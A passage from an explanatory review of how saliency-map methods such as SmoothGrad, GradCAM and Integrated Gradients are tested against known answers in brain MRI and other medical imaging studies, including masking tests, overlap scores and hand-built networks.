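In a linear network with a reference of zero, this is the same as Input × Gradient, which came second. The table shows how much the methods' scores differed from those of the plain gradient with everything outside the brain set to zero. Correlation and overlap both measure how well a map agrees with the artificial enlargement.

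| Method | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | +87% | +78% |
| Input × Gradient | +56% | +40% |
| Gradient SHAP | −10% | +1% |
| Guided GradCAM | −117% | −96% |
| Guided Backpropagation | −163% | −95% |
| Plain gradient, not masked | −163% | −95% |

The plain gradient failed mainly because most of its map lay outside the brain, and masking the background improved its performance to middling. This failure is only weak evidence against SmoothGrad, because Guo and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad and it had few false positives in Siegel and colleagues' benchmark.

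The artificially enlarged region is also only part of the correct answer. The network trained on edited scans had an average error of 4.33 years, compared with 4.87 for one trained on the originals. Most of the information about age was therefore available without the enlargement, so a map that highlighted the cortex could have accurately shown what the network used. Guo and colleagues also compared maps from healthy and injured people and judged that the methods worked despite the injuries, but this part of the study had no known correct region to check the maps against.

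The third comparison used experts' outlines of tumours. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) tested six networks that sort two-dimensional scans into three types of tumour or none. The highest point of a map fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of images, a rate reached by GradCAM on one network. The share of a map's total that fell inside the tumour was 1.4 to 2.6 times what chance would give for Integrated Gradients, and 1.7 to 3.0 times for LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the results. Asare tested Integrated Gradients on only 40 images and LIME on only 20, compared with 165 for GradCAM.

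Another of Asare's experiments suggests that GradCAM, rather than the networks, was probably at fault. For the three networks built on plain vision transformers, between 48% and 60% of GradCAM's total lay outside the brain. Yet blacking out the background lowered these networks' accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while blacking out the brain reduced it to between 26% and 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The networks evidently got most of their information from the brain. The result for blacking out the brain is less certain because Asare did not retrain the networks on the altered images. This does not affect the background result, since the networks remained accurate without retraining.

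It is harder to say whether the networks relied on the tumours. Of the 165 images with outlines, 159 had a near-duplicate in the training folder or came from a patient who also appeared there. A network might recognise such an image from details unrelated to the tumour.

All three studies found serious problems with GradCAM or its guided variant. Input × Gradient did well in both studies that tested it, even though one used natural anatomy and the other edited scans. This is consistent with the lesion experiment by Budding and colleagues, in which basic LRP also did well on brain slices.

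The scores are not comparable because the studies used different kinds of target. Siegel and colleagues used a region that they had checked by masking, Guo and colleagues used an artificial change that the network did not need, and Asare used an outline of tissue that the network may not have relied on. The studies also do not show whether SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients is better for brain scans, because none of them tested both.

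## What a passed or failed test says about a model's reasoning

On the eight constructed targets for which Siegel and colleagues report true positive rates, SmoothGrad put the right region among the top three for at least 99% of people. This result does not establish that a SmoothGrad map of a diagnosis shows how a network recognises the disease, let alone what the disease does to the brain. Readers could make four different claims from a map that highlights the hippocampus, and each claim needs its own evidence.

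| Claim | Evidence it needs | Masking test | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information about the target is in the hippocampus | New networks cannot predict the target without it | Tests this directly | Does not test this |
| This trained network uses the hippocampus | Altering the hippocampus changes the prediction more than altering a control region does | Shows this only if the network is accurate | Does not test this |
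| The map shows what this network uses | The map predicts which alterations to a scan will change the prediction | Does not test this | Tests this only if the network uses the hippocampus and nothing else |
| The disease involves the hippocampus | Studies that do not depend on the network, for example of tissue or of patients over time | Does not test this | Does not test this |

The masking test uses new networks, not the one that produced the map. If the new networks fail without the region inside the mask, but the original network is accurate, then the original must be using something in that region. This inference applies to the original network's predictions as a whole and doesn't show how much its prediction for one person depends on the region.

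### Similar overlap, different dependence

A heart ultrasound study shows how much can go wrong when researchers measure only the overlap. Han and Kim examined two models that estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The models, a transformer called VideoMAE and a convolutional network called R(2+1)D, both received 32-frame clips. Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each video, one when it was fullest and one when it was emptiest.

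The researchers divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid and computed a map for each model. They kept the highest-scoring 30% of each map and measured how much of that part fell inside the tracing. Random maps scored the same way gave a chance level of 0.164 in adults and 0.124 in children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid.

To find out whether the models used the ventricle, they replaced it in every frame with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. They did the same to a control region of equal size, and computed

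dependence = |prediction without ventricle − original| − |prediction without control region − original|

They also replaced the part of the map's highlighted region outside the ventricle, in case the model was using something the experts had not traced.

| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional, adults | Convolutional, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
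| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control's effect | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases in which neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| How well overlap predicts dependence (AUC) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two models' overlap in adults differs by 18%, but their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. In most of the transformer's cases, replacing either region hardly changed the prediction, yet the maps for these cases overlapped the ventricle almost as much as the maps for the other cases. The last row gives the probability that a case with strong dependence has a higher overlap than one with weak dependence, which is close to 50% for the transformer.

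Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks models correctly but understates the difference between them. Their results for children cast doubt even on the ranking. The convolutional network's overlap was higher in children than in adults, although the network depended on the ventricle much less in children.

The design of the intervention also mattered. When the researchers replaced the ventricle only in the two traced frames, the transformer's prediction moved by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control region. In 95% of cases, neither replacement mattered. The model could still estimate the answer from the 30 intact frames, so this result does not show that it ignores the ventricle. The maps did not single out the two traced frames, although those frames define the ejection fraction. They received 0.985 times the score they would have had if it were spread evenly over the clip.

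Some of the figures are uncertain. The paper lists raw overlaps of 0.46, 0.52 and 0.51 for three training runs of the transformer, which average 3.0 times the adult chance level, not 3.55. Using 3.0 would widen the gap in overlap from 18% to about 40%. The discrepancy may arise because the transformer's results come from a smaller sample, which may have had a lower chance level. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method, because the convolutional network's maps came from GradCAM and the transformer's from a method based on attention. Han and Kim recommend the AUC partly because it varied one-eighth as much between training runs as the overlap did. But they measured this only for the transformer, and an AUC no better than chance would also be stable, staying near 0.5 however often the model is retrained.

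The main result still holds. A map can cover the expected anatomy in people whose predictions barely depend on that anatomy. The explanation method computes the map from the model, so the paper goes too far when it says that neither the map nor the experts' tracing involves the model. But the overlap score does not measure how the model responds when the anatomy changes.

### What carries over to brain scans

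Relevance mass accuracy has the same gap, since it compares a map with an atlas region. In the ultrasound study, nobody had shown that the ventricle was the only source of information about ejection fraction, and Han and Kim concede that a model could get equivalent information from the surrounding heart muscle. Constructed targets close part of this gap. If a corrected target passes the masking test, there is no second source of usable information about it outside the mask, so a map that misses the masked area entirely is wrong if the network predicts the target accurately.

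Siegel and colleagues could use their existing networks to measure how strongly each person's prediction depends on the region, which the constructed targets do not show. Because the scans share the same coordinates, the researchers could replace the left hippocampus in one person's scan with another person's, record how much the prediction changes, and then do the same with a control region. If the prediction changed more for people whose maps had a higher RMA, the maps would contain information about individuals.

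The corrected target even supplies an approximate right answer for this experiment. If y is the original hippocampal volume, y′ the volume of the copied hippocampus and ŷ the volume predicted from the rest of the brain, the corrected target changes from y − ŷ to y′ − ŷ. The difference is

(y′ − ŷ) − (y − ŷ) = y′ − y

An ideal network's prediction would therefore change by the difference between the two volumes. The match would be rough because registration has resized the heads and the copied tissue may leave visible seams. But the experiment needs only a few extra predictions per scan, while the masking test needs two days of training for each target.

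The two-frame result shows the risk of interventions that remove too little. If a network predicts raw hippocampal volume, replacing the left hippocampus may have little effect because the network can use the right one or the ventricles instead. This is much less of a problem for a corrected target.

### A poor match can be the model's fault

When a map misses an expert's outline, researchers often blame the explanation method. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that such comparisons mainly evaluate the model. They trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise abnormalities in chest X-rays and then trained it further in two ways. One version got an extra penalty when its GradCAM maps differed from radiologists' outlines:

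loss = classification error + average squared difference between map and outline

The other version used the inverted outline, which pushed the maps away from the abnormality. The table shows the results for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and for a widened silhouette of the heart and the centre of the chest. A hit means the highest point of the map lay inside the outline.

| Finding | Version | AUC for the diagnosis | Hits |
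|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 11% |
| | Maps pushed towards the outline | 0.84 | 58% |
| | Maps pushed away | 0.83 | 3% |
| Widened centre of the chest | Original | 0.83 | 36% |
| | Maps pushed towards the outline | 0.87 | 93% |
| | Maps pushed away | 0.87 | 0% |

The explanation method was GradCAM throughout, and the two altered versions were about equally accurate. For the widened chest, GradCAM would have looked excellent in a benchmark that used one version and useless in one that used the other, because a benchmark score measures the model and the method together.

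The bad cases don't show that the model was at fault. The extra training may have taught the networks to use different parts of the X-ray, or it may have changed their maps without much effect on what they use. The second is realistic because some methods give different maps for networks that compute the same predictions in different ways. Replacing the outlined area and measuring the change in each network's output, as in the ultrasound study, could distinguish the two.

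The extra training also affected SmoothGrad. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the training with four explanation methods and three types of network, and scored the maps with the same formula as RMA. For one type of transformer, the two versions' SmoothGrad maps differed by 0.17 in this score, although the versions had nearly equal average AUCs (0.724 and 0.723). On average, SmoothGrad's scores were easier to shift than the plain gradient's, and the two transformers' scores were easier to shift than the DenseNet's. LRP's scores hardly changed, but the researchers say that the extra training worked poorly for LRP. A developer could use such training to make a network's maps look reassuring to an auditor.

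Constructed targets address much of this criticism. If a target passes the masking test, a proxy can no longer explain why a map misses the region, though context still could.

### Networks with known weights

Researchers can also obtain a known answer by building the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when researchers pair the data with handcrafted models, because many different models can fit the same data equally well.

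Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set every weight of a small image classifier themselves. Its first layer detects patterns of 3 × 3 pixels. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and then into classes such as "this pattern is in one of these two positions but not both". Each unit limits its output to between 0 and 1, so simple sums can act as logical operations:

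a AND b: a + b − 1  a OR b: a + b  NOT a: 1 − a

For example, AND gives 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 if only one of them is. Because the researchers know the whole calculation, they can trace the output back to the pixels.

Even so, they had to decide which pixels belonged in the correct map. It could include pixels that raised the score of the right class, pixels that would have raised it if their values had been different, or pixels that affected other classes. They chose the pixels that influenced the score of the right class. For an AND, both inputs get full credit, and for an OR, the active inputs share it. Someone with a different idea of importance could define a different correct map for the same network.

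SmoothGrad did reasonably well on pixels that raised the score, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.77. Precision is the fraction of marked pixels that are correct, and recall is the fraction of correct pixels that are marked. For pixels that lowered the score, recall was similar (0.75) but precision was only 0.47. The brain benchmark could not have revealed this weakness, because Siegel and colleagues take absolute values before scoring.

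Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, extended the approach to a hand-built vision transformer. They found that explanation methods can highlight every copy of a pattern when only some copies affect the output. LRP similarly tends to highlight both sides of the brain when the target is on one side, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same. The methods also failed to explain why an image belongs to a class when the reason is that something is absent. This failure could matter for diseases in which tissue disappears.

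The networks that provide this certainty are less realistic, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks are closer in complexity to those people use in practice. A method that fails on a few logical operations is hard to trust on anything larger, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a fifty-layer network that has learned to measure anatomy. With constructed targets, the network is realistic and the location of the information is known, but the network's calculation is unknown.

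*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes an approach for images that lies between the two. Researchers change individual parts of a synthetic image and derive each part's importance from the change in the trained model's output. The answer therefore comes from the model's own behaviour, as in the ultrasound study.

### The right place, but an unknown measurement

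A map that covers one ridge of the cortex does not show whether the network used the ridge's area, thickness or brightness. Networks that each used a different one of these properties could have maps in the same place with the same RMA.

In principle, a detailed map could help to tell them apart. The mean intensity m of a region with N voxels is the sum of their values divided by N, so every voxel in the region has the same gradient:

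∂m/∂xᵥ = 1/N

A network that measures mean intensity in this way would have an even map. Volume depends on where the border lies, so a network that measures volume should be most sensitive there. The sign of the gradient at the border should depend on whether the region is brighter or darker than its surroundings. But taking absolute values removes the signs, a 4 mm filter blurs the border, and RMA adds up everything inside the mask.

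The ten constructed targets cannot test this, because each comes from a different region. The correction also allows proxies within a region. Siegel and colleagues exclude all measures of the target region from the regression, so the corrected volume of the caudate may still be related to the caudate's brightness. A network could then use brightness to help predict volume. It would fail when the region was masked, and its map would highlight the correct region, so neither the masking test nor the overlap score would reveal the proxy.

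A network that measures the shrinkage of the hippocampus and one that measures its brightness might give similar maps, but in a clinic, a change of scanner settings could affect the second much more. One test would be to brighten the region slightly in every scan and see whether the predicted volume changes. Another would be to construct two targets from the same region, such as the volume and the intensity of the putamen, and correct each for the other.

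### From constructed targets to lesions

Siegel and colleagues planned their benchmark as a series of increasingly realistic tasks, and the corrected targets and artificial diseases are the first two. In the third, a network estimates a person's load of white matter hyperintensities, which are patches of damaged tissue that appear bright on T2 FLAIR scans. Their number and position differ from person to person. UK Biobank provides outlines of each person's lesions, drawn automatically by a program called BIANCA, and these serve as the correct answer.

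The network predicted lesion volume with an R² of 0.93. SmoothGrad located the lesions best of all the methods, and GradCAM failed again. This is evidence that SmoothGrad also works for a real clinical measure and for targets whose location varies between people. The researchers add that its maps of individual lesions are less sharp than its maps of simple targets. Their published group map is a poor guide to an ordinary patient's map because it shows the people with the heaviest 1% of lesion loads, and the researchers multiplied its values by four to make it easier to see.

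The lesion outlines are a less reliable answer key than the known locations of the constructed targets. The main text describes the target as overall lesion load, but the supplement defines it as the volume of lesions around the ventricles only. If the outlines also include lesions deeper in the white matter, a map gets credit for highlighting tissue that does not count towards the target. Lesions are also conspicuous, and those around the ventricles lie next to some of the sharpest edges in the brain, so a method that only highlights bright patches or edges could score well.

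Siegel and colleagues report no masking test for this stage, and the usual one would not work because the size of the holes would reveal the lesion volume. A better test would fill the lesions with the brightness of healthy white matter and run the existing network on the altered scans, which would resemble training scans of people with few lesions. Filling all the lesions should bring the network's estimate close to zero, and filling half the lesion volume should roughly halve it. Filling one lesion at a time and comparing each drop in the estimate with that lesion's score on the map would test whether the map shows what the network uses.

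### Brain age and the list of seventeen regions

The last stage returns to brain age, where no mask can serve as the correct answer. Siegel and colleagues trained a network on T1 scans of 27,513 healthy people and explained its predictions for another 1,172. They ranked 101 brain regions in the same way as for the true positive rate and compared the top 17 with 17 regions in which a 2011 analysis by Walhovd and colleagues had found consistent changes with age:

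score = number of the top 17 regions that are on the list / 17

SmoothGrad did well, but the researchers call this a plausibility check because the list describes ageing brains, not the network. A network doesn't have to use every part of the brain that ages. If it estimated age only from the fluid-filled spaces, which account for five of the 17 listed regions, a faithful map would rank those five first and fill the other twelve of its top 17 places by chance. Twelve of the 96 remaining regions are on the list, so chance would add 12 × 12/96 = 1.5 listed regions on average, for a score of 6.5/17 = 0.38. A map that reproduced the list would score 1.00 even if it had no connection to the network.

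The choice of regions on the list makes the problem worse, because it favors maps that rank whole structures above individual cortical folds. The list includes the cerebral cortex and the cerebral white matter as single regions, along with the cerebellum, the brain stem, the ventricles and most of the deep structures, but none of the 74 ridges and grooves into which the atlas divides each side of the cortex. Merging left and right leaves 101 regions, of which 101 − 74 = 27 are not individual folds, and all 17 regions on the list are among those 27. A random ranking would score 17/101 = 0.17, but a map that ranked the 27 regions above the folds, in random order, would score 17/27 = 0.63. If the network relied on the thinning of a few particular folds, a map that correctly highlighted them would lose points.

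The test can still detect a map that makes no anatomical sense, but a high score adds little evidence that a map reflects the network. According to the funding record of the University of Tübingen project, however, well-documented age-related brain changes provide "known ground truth" for evaluating explanations. Siegel and colleagues are more careful, stating in their limitations that these changes are not absolute ground truth.

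Judging maps by their plausibility is common. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, Fotopoulos and others reviewed 371 publications that applied explanation methods to cancer imaging. Of these, 178 did not validate their explanations, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users, and only ten used quantitative measures.

The benchmark also does not settle the disagreement about multiple sclerosis. SmoothGrad's record on constructed targets is a reason to give its maps more weight than LRP's, but the brain-age network could use the ventricles in ways that no constructed target tests. A direct test would edit a patient's scan to shrink the ventricles to the size of a matched control's, then measure the change in predicted age. If the predicted age fell substantially, the enlarged ventricles had been raising it, whatever the maps showed.

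Even that result would describe the network, not the disease. Siegel and colleagues warn that a sound explanation method can accurately show that a network relies on scanner differences or an unbalanced mix of patients. They cite an estimate that up to half of explanations in real-world settings may reflect such spurious associations. To learn whether a region contributes to a disease, a neurologist needs evidence from outside the network, such as follow-up scans, tissue samples or the effects of treatment.

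### What nobody has tested yet

All the networks in the benchmark were convolutional. Transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, so the results may not apply to them. The standard settings for explanation methods also need rethinking for transformers. In the tumour study *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, one transformer made its final prediction from a single summary of the image, so the patches in its last layer had no gradient and GradCAM had to use an earlier layer.

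The scans came from one research programme that used the same model of scanner and a standard procedure. But hospitals use many scanners and settings, and a method such as Input × Gradient depends directly on the brightness values. Siegel and colleagues call for tests with functional MRI, diffusion MRI (which measures the movement of water in tissue) and more varied clinical data. Functional MRI would need new constructed targets. Because it consists of many images over time, an intervention would also have to alter the region in all of them to avoid the mistake that the two-frame ultrasound experiment exposed.

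The University of Tübingen project, which began in January 2026, addresses some of these gaps. It will compare explanation methods across network designs and on clinically relevant patterns. According to the German Research Foundation's record, the researchers plan to use up to 100,000 scans from UK Biobank and NAKO, a large German population study, and to run tests with corrected targets, multiple sclerosis lesions and brain age. They also plan to study the influence of demographic factors and to publish a validation protocol, open-source software and guidelines for clinical use.

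One stated aim of the project is to establish when explanation methods capture "genuine neuroanatomical features rather than spurious correlations". Showing genuine anatomy is a different goal from showing what a network relies on. If a network has learned a spurious correlation, a good map should expose it, and a map that showed only genuine anatomy would hide the problem from the doctor. The published descriptions do not mention experiments that alter a scan and measure how an existing network responds, which would be the most direct way to tell a faithful map from one that is only plausible.
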